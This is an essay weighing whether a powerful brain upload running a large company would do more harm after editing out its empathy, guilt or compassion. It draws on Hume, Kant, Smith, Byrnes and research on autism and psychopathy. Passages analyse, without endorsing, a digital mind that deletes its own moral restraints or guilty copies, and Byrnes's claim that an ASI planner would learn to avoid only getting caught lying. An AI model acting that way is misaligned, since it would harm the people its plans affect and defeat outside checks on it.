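# Whether removing empathy or guilt would make powerful uploads more dangerous

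## Uploads, moral emotions and the edit in question

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a human mind that runs as software, made by copying the working structure of a brain closely enough for the copy to do what the brain did. No uploads exist yet, but one might be able to change itself in ways that no human can, including by changing its emotions. Would a powerful upload do more harm if it deleted the empathy or guilt that got in the way of its aims?

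Few authors directly discuss removing empathy or guilt from powerful uploads. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on humans, who each have one body and usually an employer who can dismiss them, so any conclusion about uploads drawn from it is an inference.

### What an upload is

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several ways to create an upload. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to a single neuron, learn to do what it does and replace it, until no original neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could record a living brain in the same detail, and Chalmers did not expect such technology soon.

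Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He leans towards yes on consciousness and is unsure about identity. Neither question needs an answer here, because harm to others depends on what the upload does. Chalmers imagines a "functional isomorph", a copy in which each computational element has exactly the inputs and outputs of the neuron it replaces, so that the whole behaves as the original would. If a person lies awake after dismissing someone and then tries to make it up to them, their isomorph would go through matching steps and try to make amends too, whether or not it felt anything. "Guilt" in an upload can therefore mean whatever affects its behaviour in the way guilt affects a person's.

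The copy does have to work for the same reasons as the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses this requirement to distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one.

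An emulation contains the mechanism that made the person hesitate, so an edit could target it. A diary model may produce contrite sentences with nothing inside it that corresponds to contrition, and then there is no obvious part to delete. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 would not be an upload by the same test. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, and non-invasive scans cannot pick out single neurons.

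Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that work on emulating the human brain is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre out of more than a million. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's brain and have built models on them, but "we have not uploaded flies", as Mineault (2026) reminded readers in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after a run of viral demonstrations.

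### Why an upload could be fast, numerous and editable

Uploads would get their speed from hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough machines. Even a much smaller speed advantage would matter. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

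"Given enough machines" is a large proviso. In the web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale model at about 10^19 operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling an upload's speed would at first cost about double the hardware. On that footing an upload at a thousand times human speed would need something like 10^22 operations a second. More processors do not always buy more speed, either. By Amdahl's law, which Sotala brings in as a caution, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

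1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

When f is 0.95, the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 20, however many processors are used. Sotala suggests that the spare capacity might be used for something like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once without speeding up any of them.

An upload is software, so it can be copied exactly for the price of the hardware needed to run the copy. A child needs nine months of gestation and then, as Sotala notes, close to two or even three decades before it can do productive work. The copy starts with the original's skills and character, including any edits made to that character.

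Drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, Sotala suggests that an upload could edit itself by imitating the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering on its emulated neurons. It could try thousands of changes on copies of itself, test the copies at length and delete the ones that turned out badly. He considers removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, which would give the upload an obvious advantage over human workers. The same reasoning could easily extend to guilt, which also takes up working time.

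It is less clear whether an upload would know what to change in its own brain to remove an emotion. Sotala warns that self-modification may be hard for uploads if uploading arrives before anyone fully understands the brain, and there are signs that it could. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, observes that scientists have the full wiring diagram of a one-millimetre worm and still cannot emulate its brain activity. He concludes that wiring alone holds too little information. Some of the missing information is chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. In people, drugs that act on those signals can change mood, so a careless emulation might have altered emotions before anybody chose to alter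 them. This is an inference, and nobody knows yet whether one emotion could be removed without damaging others.

### Six reactions to one wrong

The words for these emotions are easy to confuse, and the differences between them matter a lot. An example is a person with an ordinary brain who has just harmed a colleague. Ruth leads a team. She has let her director believe that an expensive mistake was Daniel's when it was hers, and Daniel has lost a project he had worked on for a year. An hour later she passes his desk and sees him packing up the files.

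Ruth feels affective empathy if she feels something like Daniel's dejection because he feels it. Cognitive empathy is working out what he is thinking. Ruth could work out that Daniel thinks the director has turned against him and does not suspect her, without sharing any of his feelings. She could then use that knowledge to comfort him or to make sure he never finds out. Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is caring how things go for Daniel and wanting them to go better, and it need not be painful. Personal distress is the knot in her stomach that she wants gone. Going back by another corridor might relieve it just as well as helping him would.

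Guilt is about the act, while shame is about the person who did it. When Ruth feels guilty, she feels bad about the lie and wants to go to the director and put it right. Guilt can also come beforehand, when she notices what she is about to say and stops. When she feels ashamed, she thinks she must be a rotten person and wants to hide, or to deny the lie, perhaps even to persuade herself that Daniel was careless anyway.

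In real life most of these occur together, but changing the story can separate them. Suppose another manager had told the lie. Ruth could still share Daniel's dejection and wish him better luck, but she would have done nothing to feel guilty about. Or suppose the project was to be a surprise, so Daniel never learns what he lost and goes home cheerful. Ruth would then have no dejection to share, but she could feel just as guilty. This second version is closer to the position of anyone who runs something large, since many of the people they hurt will never know who hurt them, or that anyone did.

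Compassion and guilt also differ in what would make them stop. If somebody else found Daniel a better project, Ruth's compassion would be satisfied, but she would still feel guilty because the lie would remain uncorrected.

From here on, "moral emotions" means affective empathy, compassion and guilt. The term excludes personal distress because it motivates someone to relieve their own discomfort, and shame because it can lead them to hide what they did as easily as to repair the harm.

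### The case and the four edits

Suppose an upload of someone with Ruth's ordinary conscience runs a company with a few hundred thousand employees. It works at a hundred times human speed through a thousand copies of itself, each managing a different part of the business. It doesn't want to hurt anyone, but its plans involve closing plants and ending contracts with small suppliers, and the copies read the letters that come in afterwards.

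This slows them down. A copy that has read two hundred such letters puts off the next closure or reopens the last one. Guilt arrives later and costs more, as copies go back over finished decisions and spend money on people to whom the company owes nothing in law. The upload comes to regard all this as a fault in the machinery, much like fatigue, and it looks for a fix. Four are open to it:

- The distress edit removes personal distress. The upload still feels with people and still cares about them, but the letters no longer make it want to look away.
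- The empathy edit removes all affective empathy, along with any distress that grows out of it. The upload knows how the letter-writers feel and wants them to do well, and feels none of it itself.
- The guilt edit removes guilt, both after a wrong and in advance of one. Other people's suffering still moves the upload, but its own part in causing the suffering does not.
- The full edit removes all of these and compassion too.

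None of the four affects shame or cognitive empathy. The upload needs cognitive empathy to manage people, and even after the full edit it can predict very well what the people it hurts will think and do.

The edits also don't make the upload believe anything false. Sotala calls that kind of escape wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that its goals seem achieved when they are not. His example is an upload that escapes its stress over the deaths of its friends by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. He adds that a mind in this state may no longer want to be repaired. This worry seems to apply to guilt as well, though he is not writing about it. An upload that had hurt people after the guilt edit would not feel remorse for what it had done, though it might have other good reasons to want its guilt back.

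An upload could also get part of the effect without any edit. Sotala mentions that an upload could save a snapshot of itself while rested and motivated, then delete each copy as it tires and start again from the snapshot. It could do the same when a copy feels guilty. The replacement would not remember closing the plant, so it would have nothing to regret, although it would still feel any guilt that comes before an act. This method requires no understanding of how the brain produces guilt, so it might be available long before any of the four edits.

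### What would make the upload more dangerous

Here, an edit makes an upload more dangerous if the upload would do more expected harm to others with the edit than without it, in the same job and under the same outside pressures. Any danger that a thousand copies of an ordinary executive might pose without the edit is a separate issue.

Expected harm weighs each harmful thing the upload might do by how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen. For possible actions a,

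expected harm = Σ w(a) × s(a) × h(a),

where w(a) is the probability that the upload attempts a, s(a) is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and h(a) is the harm to others if it does. An "attempt" includes going ahead with a plan whose side effects the upload foresees and accepts. Willingness to harm is a matter of w. Ability to harm raises s, and it also adds actions to the list that a weaker agent could not consider. External checks are whatever stops harm from outside the agent, such as law, rivals, dependence on others or fear of discovery. They lower s when they block an attempt, and they lower w when the prospect of getting caught puts the upload off.

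Editing out guilt solely to remove a delay will tend to increase an upload's ability to do harm, whatever it does to the upload's willingness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited upload makes 1,000 decisions a day in which it could gain by hurting someone. It tries to do so in one out of a hundred, and outside checks stop half of those attempts, so five harms a day get through. If the edit only doubled the upload's pace, ten would get through, even though the upload was no more ruthless. The edit would also have to halve the rate at which the upload tries to hurt people just to keep the total at five a day.

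People who think about moral emotions hold roughly three views on what the edits would do. On the restraint view, moral emotions are mainly what keeps people from harming others when they would gain from it, so an upload that deleted them would be more dangerous. On the reason view, an agent that understands why hurting people is wrong can restrain itself without the feelings, so deleting them need not make it more dangerous. On the misleading-empathy view, sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to helping them and sometimes leads to cruelty, so an upload that stopped doing it might cause less harm. This last view concerns the distress and empathy edits, and someone could hold it and still think the full edit would be catastrophic.

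## The case that moral emotions restrain powerful minds

The restraint view goes back at least to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that moral judgement and motivation rest on emotion. Philosophers call this position moral sentimentalism. If he was right, an upload that deleted all its feeling for other people would have no motive to spare them except its own advantage, however well it understood what it was doing to them.

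### Why knowing about harm may not be enough

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Applied to an edited upload, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reason does two things. It works out how ideas relate, as in arithmetic, and it discovers facts, above all facts about causes and effects.
2. Neither of these moves anyone by itself. Hume's example is a merchant adding up his accounts. He does it because he wants to know what he owes, and without some such want the total would be nothing to him.
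3. So a motive needs a passion, which is Hume's word for any desire, aversion or emotion. Reason can then show what would satisfy it.
4. A passion is not a claim about the world, so it can't be false. Reasoning can only expose a mistake behind it, such as a danger that isn't there or a plan that won't work.
5. Somebody else's pain is a fact. A mind with fellow feeling wants to prevent it. A mind without any takes account of it only where it helps or hinders something else that the mind wants.

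Hume doubted that any human being wholly lacked fellow feeling. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asks whether anyone would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. An upload with both empathy and guilt removed might be that indifferent to another person's pain.

In the same book, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks people follow the rules of justice with one another because they all gain by it. Humans would gain nothing by following those rules with the creatures, so only compassion and kindness would restrain them. A powerful upload's position would be much like that of Hume's humans if, for example, it could cancel small suppliers' contracts. The more power it has over the suppliers, the less it needs their cooperation, and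 the more its restraint has to come from its own feelings.

Hume also considers a "sensible knave", who is generally honest but cheats whenever it looks safe. He admits that if the knave feels no reluctance to cheat, it will be hard to find an argument that persuades him. He adds that such people tend to overreach and get caught, but this is less reassuring if the knave is an upload that can think a hundred times faster than its victims.

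Moral rationalists, who take the reason view, reject the second step. But even if Hume is right about that step, his argument shows less about the four edits than it seems to. He counts calm desires, including general benevolence and kindness to children, as passions, and says people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. An upload that calmly wanted people to do well, and never felt a pang, would have all the motivation his argument requires. So the argument gives a reason not to remove compassion, but it gives a reason not to remove affective empathy only if compassion depends on it. Hume's account in the *Treatise* suggests that it might, since he thinks we come to care about strangers largely because our idea of what they feel turns into a feeling of our own.

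### Rules that need a feeling behind them

When people could gain by hurting someone, they usually rely on a rule against it rather than consulting their feelings each time. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that ordinary moral judgement needs both rules about what is forbidden and an emotional reaction to the things they forbid. The reaction alone isn't enough, because people are also upset by the suffering of earthquake victims, and nobody thinks the earthquake did wrong. With only a rule, hurting someone would seem no worse than wearing the wrong school uniform.

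Psychologists tell the two sorts of rule apart by asking what would happen if somebody in charge lifted them. Children tend to say that chewing gum in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Nichols predicted that a rule with a strong emotion behind it would behave like the rule against hitting, even if it had nothing to do with harm. He tested this with table manners. One of his cases was a dinner guest who spits into his water before drinking it. People tended to say that this would be wrong even if the host permitted it, which they did not say about breaches of etiquette that disgusted nobody. Participants who were hard to disgust were readier to accept the host's permission. (Nichols also relied on studies of moral judgement in psychopathy, which later researchers have disputed.)

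If the same holds for harm, an upload that had removed its moral emotions would still know the rule against hurting people, but would treat it more like a rule of etiquette, which someone in authority can waive. An upload with no one above it could waive the rule itself.

The experiment doesn't establish this. It measured what people said about disgust, and nobody had to give up anything to follow the rule. The participants who were hard to disgust may have been that way since childhood, so the result can't show whether removing a feeling from an adult would weaken a rule the adult already holds. Nichols also has indirect historical evidence. He found that the rules against disgusting acts in a sixteenth-century handbook of manners by Erasmus had survived to the present more often than its other rules. This suggests that rules with no feeling behind them fade over generations. It doesn't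 show whether they fade within a single mind, though an upload running at a hundred times human speed would live through a century of experience in a year.

### Huck Finn, Himmler and Edwards

An agent that does great harm often has a theory that justifies the harm. Fellow feeling might stop it from acting on the theory. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) looks at what happens when sympathy conflicts with a "bad morality", meaning principles he deeply disapproves of. He uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow feeling, including reluctance to bring misfortune on someone.

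In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to torment him. He has grown up believing that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, so he thinks he is helping to rob her. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them, can't get the words out, and says "He's white." Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim, and the only thing against it is that he feels sick about it.

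On Bennett's reading, Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the Nazi concentration camps, also felt a conflict between his sympathy and his principles, and he followed his principles. In a speech to SS generals, he praised the men who had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had remained "decent fellows". He wanted them to become neither heartless nor so soft that they broke down. He himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. Bennett mostly accepts this testimony, which is generous, since a man giving such a speech had good reason to describe himself as sensitive. But if Bennett is right, a mass murderer can feel enough sympathy to become ill and still continue killing.

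Bennett's third case, Jonathan Edwards, is the closest to an upload that edits itself. Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, believed that God rightly torments sinners for ever. He argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment. He added that the saints in heaven would watch without pity, because they would know that pity was not fitting. Bennett suspects that Edwards felt little ordinary sympathy that could conflict with his principles. Edwards never tormented the damned himself. An upload that removed its compassion because compassion kept interfering with its plans would be doing what Edwards expected of the saints, but it would also be running a company and could carry out those plans.

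Bennett thinks people should check their principles against their sympathies and give the sympathies real weight, but not always follow them. A mother who can't bear to hand her screaming child to the doctor, for example, may be wrong to give in to the feeling.

A simple formula describes how much protection sympathy gives. Suppose an agent's principles recommend something terrible with probability p, and sympathy then fails to stop the agent with probability q. The terrible thing happens with probability p × q. Removing sympathy sets q to 1, which doubles the risk if q was one half but hardly changes it if q was already close to 1, as it was for Himmler.

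There is reason to think that q is often high. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that even Huck's sympathy is a poor check on his principles. Late in the novel, Jim is locked in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom prefers to draw the escape out for three weeks to make it like an adventure story. The boys hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which smashes his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, spiders and snakes. Huck raises a few practical objections but otherwise goes along. Even on the raft, when Jim talks about getting his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner. Clarke thinks Huck's principles shape his sympathies, so both go wrong together.

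This is a serious but not fatal problem for Bennett's lesson. Clarke also notes that white Missourians often objected to selling enslaved people to the harsher plantations down the river, and that Huck disapproves of sales that split up families. So people could object to particular cruelties without opposing slavery itself. If sympathy motivated those objections, it did some good even where nearly everyone shared the bad principle.

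Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher whom Clarke discusses, thinks that Huck protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person, though he never puts the thought into words. If so, editing Huck's feelings might have left in place part of what saved Jim. Clarke doubts that Huck ever saw Jim that way. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against philosophers who deny that he deserves praise, but expected harm depends only on what he does.

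The story gives less support to the idea that guilt restrains people. Huck paddles off to betray Jim because he feels guilty, and his sympathy for Jim stops him. Removing Huck's guilt would have made Jim safer. Guilt pushes people to follow whatever principles they hold, so it restrains them from harm only as far as those principles condemn it.

### Byrnes's account of why people are not ruthless

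Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a mechanism that would explain both why people care about others and why they so often stop. *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to seek whatever has led to reward. Rewards here are positive or negative signals sent by inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, for example, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese itself. Whatever a mouse or person had in mind just before a positive signal comes to seem good in itself, and so becomes a desire. The brain unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

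Morris and Cushman (2018) also describe the main theories of why people obey norms as theories of reward learning, and *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. Byrnes goes further and proposes a specific brain circuit that he thinks underlies compassion, spite and much of people's concern for status and norms. Its effect depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

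| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis that Byrnes bases on everyday behaviour and on comparisons with better-understood systems such as hunger. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would sort friends from enemies.

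Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, even when the friend is far away. Byrnes compares this to seeing a big spider and then shutting your eyes. You don't relax, because the system that alarms you reacts to the thought of a spider as well as to the sight of one. Similarly, just believing that a friend is miserable is unpleasant.

It can also fail to hurt. Byrnes lists five ways:

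- You aren't thinking about the person.
- You don't see them as a person at all.
- You see them as an enemy.
- They seem unimportant.
- You wrongly believe that they are doing fine.

All five are also ways to escape the discomfort. Relieving someone's suffering makes the bad feeling go away, but so does looking elsewhere or deciding that they brought it on themselves. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever face suffering than that they look away. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the explanation, because it feels good to be someone others would admire for caring.

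Approval Reward makes praise from people you like or admire feel good and their blame feel bad. Imagining their reaction produces a fainter version of the same feeling, and Byrnes suspects that people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks pride in good conduct comes from these imagined reactions.

Byrnes also uses this idea to explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Someone who finds an unlocked till can be certain that no one will find out and still feel bad at the thought of taking the money, because the situation resembles others in which someone did find out. Being certain doesn't remove the feeling right away, just as knowing that a spider is sealed in a box doesn't immediately calm the person sitting on it. Byrnes thinks this effect may be quite small, and he still expects people to break norms more often when they are confident of getting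 away with it.

Approval Reward also doesn't favour any particular norms. People take on the norms of those they admire, and some people admire ruthlessness. It may explain Huck's worst behaviour, if he cared more at that moment about Tom's good opinion than about Jim's teeth. Powerful people can also choose their company, and Byrnes thinks Approval Reward leads them to choose flatterers.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that a system able to found and run companies for years must have some way of finding actions that work. It might copy skilled humans, in which case it may pick up their decency along with their skills. Or it might want certain outcomes and search for actions that would bring them about. Nothing in such a search rules out a cruel method unless cruelty counts against the outcome, and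 even "it's bad to lie" tends to turn into "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans plan this way too, but evolution gave them social instincts, so they also care about what happens to other people.

Byrnes is writing about AI systems, so applying his argument to uploads is an inference. In one way it fits uploads better than it fits today's chatbots, because an upload would have the brain's own machinery for planning. But his evidence that planners are ruthless by default applies less directly to uploads, because it comes from people's experience of building artificial learners, which never had a conscience. An upload would start with decades of friendships, habits and beliefs about right and wrong. On Byrnes's account these would fade once nothing rewarded them, but he doesn't say how quickly this would happen in an adult.

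Byrnes's nearest human example is sociopathy, his word for roughly what this report calls psychopathy. He suggests that its root cause is low physiological arousal, a weak bodily response to things that other people find gripping. Arousal multiplies the output of his proposed circuit, so someone with very little arousal would feel only faint Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, while hunger and most other drives would keep their normal strength. Byrnes offers this as a simple theory that he likes, and it is no better established than the circuit. He also thinks that low arousal causes the boredom and thrill-seeking that get many sociopaths into trouble. If he is right, an upload that removed only its moral emotions could be as callous as a sociopath but much more patient, because it would not have that boredom and thrill-seeking.

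### What the restraint view predicts for each edit

The distress edit looks like the mildest of the four. Hume and Bennett give little reason to fear it, but Byrnes gives some. In his account, the same unpleasant feeling makes people look away from suffering and makes them relieve it, so an upload might not be able to remove the urge to look away without weakening the urge to help. If it could separate the two, the edit might even help, because a copy that no longer dreaded the letters could keep reading them.

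The danger of removing empathy depends almost entirely on whether compassion can last without shared feeling. Hume's argument allows for a calm benevolence that is not painful to the person who has it. On Byrnes's account, that benevolence seems less secure, because a desire for other people's welfare needs continued reward. Approval Reward might provide this for as long as the upload admired people who cared about others. On this view, removing empathy is a gamble whose result might not show for some time.

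Guilt pushes people to follow their principles, so its value depends on how good those principles are. Huck's were terrible, but the upload began as someone with Ruth's ordinary conscience, so its principles are mostly decent, and the guilt edit should make it more willing to do harm. Losing guilt may also matter more for the upload than it would for Ruth. An agent sympathizes mainly with people it is paying attention to, and nobody could pay attention to each of several hundred thousand employees. Guilt doesn't require visible suffering, as in the version of Ruth's story where Daniel goes home cheerful, so the upload could feel guilty about breaking a promise to everyone at a plant even if it had never pictured any of them.

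Removing only guilt could be difficult, though. If Byrnes is right that imagined disapproval keeps people honest when they are alone, the same mechanism probably contributes to both guilt and shame. Removing the whole mechanism would affect much more than guilt, but an edit that left shame intact might also leave some of the restraint, along with the urge to hide what the upload had done.

The full edit is the clearest danger on the restraint view. The upload would still want its company to grow, but it would have no desire for anyone else's welfare and no feeling to interrupt it when an argument like Edwards's led to a monstrous conclusion. It would still feel shame, so it might care how it looked to those whose opinion mattered to it. But while Ruth can't choose her director or colleagues, the upload could turn for approval to a thousand copies of itself, all with the same edit.

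## The case that reason can sustain morality without moral emotions

Hume's case for the restraint view rested on the claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act, which moral rationalists deny. They think recognizing that an act would wrong somebody can be enough to stop a person from doing it, whether or not the person feels sorry for the victim. If they are right, an upload could delete its empathy and guilt and still keep its promises.

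### Kant's cold benefactor

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant finds this amiable but gives it no moral worth, since the man is doing what he likes and it is only luck that what he likes is right. Then grief leaves the man unable to feel anything for other people, but he makes himself help because he ought to. Kant also imagines an honest man who never had much sympathy and who bears his own troubles so patiently that other people's don't move him. This man helps from duty too, and Kant thinks this shows the highest worth of character.

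The grieving man is the closer match for an edited upload, because he had sympathy and lost it as an adult.

Expected harm depends on how reliably people do the right thing, not on the moral worth of their actions. Kant thinks that people who do the right thing for reasons other than its being right will often do the wrong thing. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and kindly helps, though the person is stealing a painting.

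According to Kant, respect for the moral law moves the cold man. Kant explains the law with the example of a person in difficulties who is considering a promise he doesn't mean to keep. The person asks whether he could want everyone to act on his maxim, the policy behind his action. If everyone in difficulties made false promises, nobody would believe them, and his own would get him nothing. His plan works only as long as other people don't do the same, so he is making an exception of himself. Kant thinks that anyone who understands this will feel respect for the law, and that this respect can outweigh whatever the lie would have gained.

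Kant's cold man, who helps others from duty without sympathy, still feels respect for the moral law. Kant admits in a footnote that respect is a feeling, but he says that reason produces it, which makes it different from inclination or fear. He also calls it the law's effect on a person. That suggests that understanding the law restrains the person and the feeling only accompanies that understanding, in which case an upload could lose the feeling and keep the restraint. But respect that holds someone back from a lie looks a lot like guilt felt in advance. If the feeling is what restrains people, removing an upload's guilt might also remove its restraint.

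In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that understanding can move people to act, comparing concern for others with ordinary prudence. Someone who books a dentist's appointment to avoid toothache next month feels no pain now. Nagel thinks they want to avoid the toothache because they see that they will have a reason to avoid it, so the desire follows from the reason. He argues that another person's pain can give someone a reason in much the same way, since that person is just as real as one's own future self. A follower of Hume will reply that people have a standing desire for their own future good and may have none for other people's. Behavior can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the person to book the appointment. But an upload would still plan for next year after all four edits, so it would at least keep the ability to act for the sake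 of something it doesn't currently feel.

Kant's view is attractive when the agent is powerful. He describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. That shopkeeper has no reason to stay honest once he can cheat safely, and Hume's sensible knave is in much the same position. Someone who is honest from duty asks only whether his policy could be a law for everyone, and the answer does not change when he becomes powerful enough to lie safely.

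It is less clear that the test gives the right answer on helping people. Later in the *Groundwork*, Kant considers a prosperous man who harms nobody but would rather not help anyone. Kant grants that a world of such people could exist, but objects that the man can't want to live in it, because he may one day need help himself. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick replied that a strong man might weigh his chances and decide he would gain more if nobody helped anybody. An upload with a thousand copies of itself could easily reach the same conclusion about its small suppliers. Kant also held that one must never treat people merely as means. This rule doesn't depend on needing their help, but it is harder to derive from consistency alone.

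Kant's case for the cold man assumes that the man is already committed to doing right. Self-control and calm reflection are useful to good and bad people alike, and Kant says a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him "far more dangerous".

### Conscience and distant strangers

Adam Smith, a friend of Hume's, wrote at length about sympathy but did not think it strong enough to explain why people accept large losses to avoid harming strangers. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up China. A humane man in Europe hears the news, expresses his sorrow, reflects on how fragile life is, and then goes about his business as if nothing had happened. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million people he had never seen to save it.

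Smith says "reason, principle, conscience" stop the man, and he pictures them as an impartial spectator inside us. The spectator reminds the man that he is only one of the multitude, no better than anyone else in it, and that people would rightly hate him if he put his finger first. Benevolence, which Smith calls a "feeble spark", can't be stopping him, since he slept soundly after the earthquake.

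An upload running a large company is in a position much like that of Smith's European. It can ruin people it will never meet, and it may feel little for any one of them even before its empathy is removed. If conscience was already the main thing keeping it from harming people that distant, losing empathy would change less than the restraint view suggests.

Smith relies on feeling as well as reason, however. At the end of the passage he calls the motive a "stronger love", a love of what is honourable and noble and of the dignity of our own characters. This is a feeling about oneself, and it resembles the pride in good conduct that Byrnes traces to imagined approval. None of the four edits, as defined, removes it. But the thought of deserving other people's hatred is close to guilt, so the guilt edit should worry an upload with Smith's kind of conscience more than the empathy edit.

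In the story, conscience keeps the man from sacrificing other people's lives to save his finger, but it doesn't lead him to send the survivors any money.

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning can take people further. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts with people who live in a group and have to justify their actions to one another. Someone who takes more than his share of the food can't defend it by saying that it suits him, because everyone else could say the same. He needs a reason the others could accept from their own position, such as having worked harder or being ill. People who argue this way have accepted that their interests don't count for more just because they are theirs. Favoring their own group just because it is theirs then looks equally unjustified, so concern spreads to other tribes, other nations and, Singer argues, other animals that can suffer. He compares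 reasoning to an escalator because people who start may not be able to stop where they had planned.

People often do get off early. Singer suggests that they might stay on because they dislike finding that their beliefs and conduct conflict. That discomfort would survive all four edits, but an upload could relieve it by changing its beliefs instead of its conduct. The starting point is also weaker for a powerful upload, which may not need to justify itself to anybody. But it would still have the results of earlier reasoning. An upload with Ruth's ordinary upbringing would already believe that a stranger's interests matter, and it would need some argument to stop believing it.

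### The argument from autism

Kant and Smith relied on imagined people, but Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, considered real ones. People often attribute the lack of moral concern in psychopathy to a lack of empathy. Kennett pointed out that clinicians also describe autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many of them care deeply about doing the right thing. She argued that a lack of empathy therefore can't be the explanation, and that autistic people must get their moral concern from somewhere else. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, quotes her as saying that they can realise that "other people's interests are reason-giving in the same way as one's own". They may just have trouble finding out what those interests are. Kennett called the motive that remains without empathy "reverence for reason" and took it to support Kant against Hume.

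Two of Kennett's examples are autistic people who have described how they deal with others. Temple Grandin, a scientist who studies livestock handling, built what she thinks of as a library of videotapes showing how people behaved in different situations. She replays them in her mind to predict what someone will do. Jim Sinclair, a writer and activist, once met a person who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that there must be something that would help, but did not know that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks that Sinclair was moved by a wish to do the right thing, whatever it might be.

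Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that Kennett conflates two kinds of empathy. Autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy, but their affective empathy seems largely intact. In one experiment Bollard cites, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough that they did, they responded emotionally, and then offered comfort, as often as other children. In another, autistic adults did worse than a comparison group at judging people's feelings from photographs, but once the experimenters told them the right answers, their emotional reactions were about as strong as the comparison group's.

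Bollard also points out that the stories don't reveal anyone's motive. Sinclair may have acted from duty, from a wish to do what people normally do, or simply because another person's tears were upsetting.

The evidence on affective empathy is more mixed than her reply suggests. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, Kimmig, Burger and colleagues compared 34 autistic people with 33 others and reported differences in both kinds of empathy. They also note that earlier findings on affective empathy vary, perhaps because researchers have measured it in different ways. But Kennett's argument needs people who lack affective empathy and are still conscientious, and a group in which most people have a good deal of it can't provide them.

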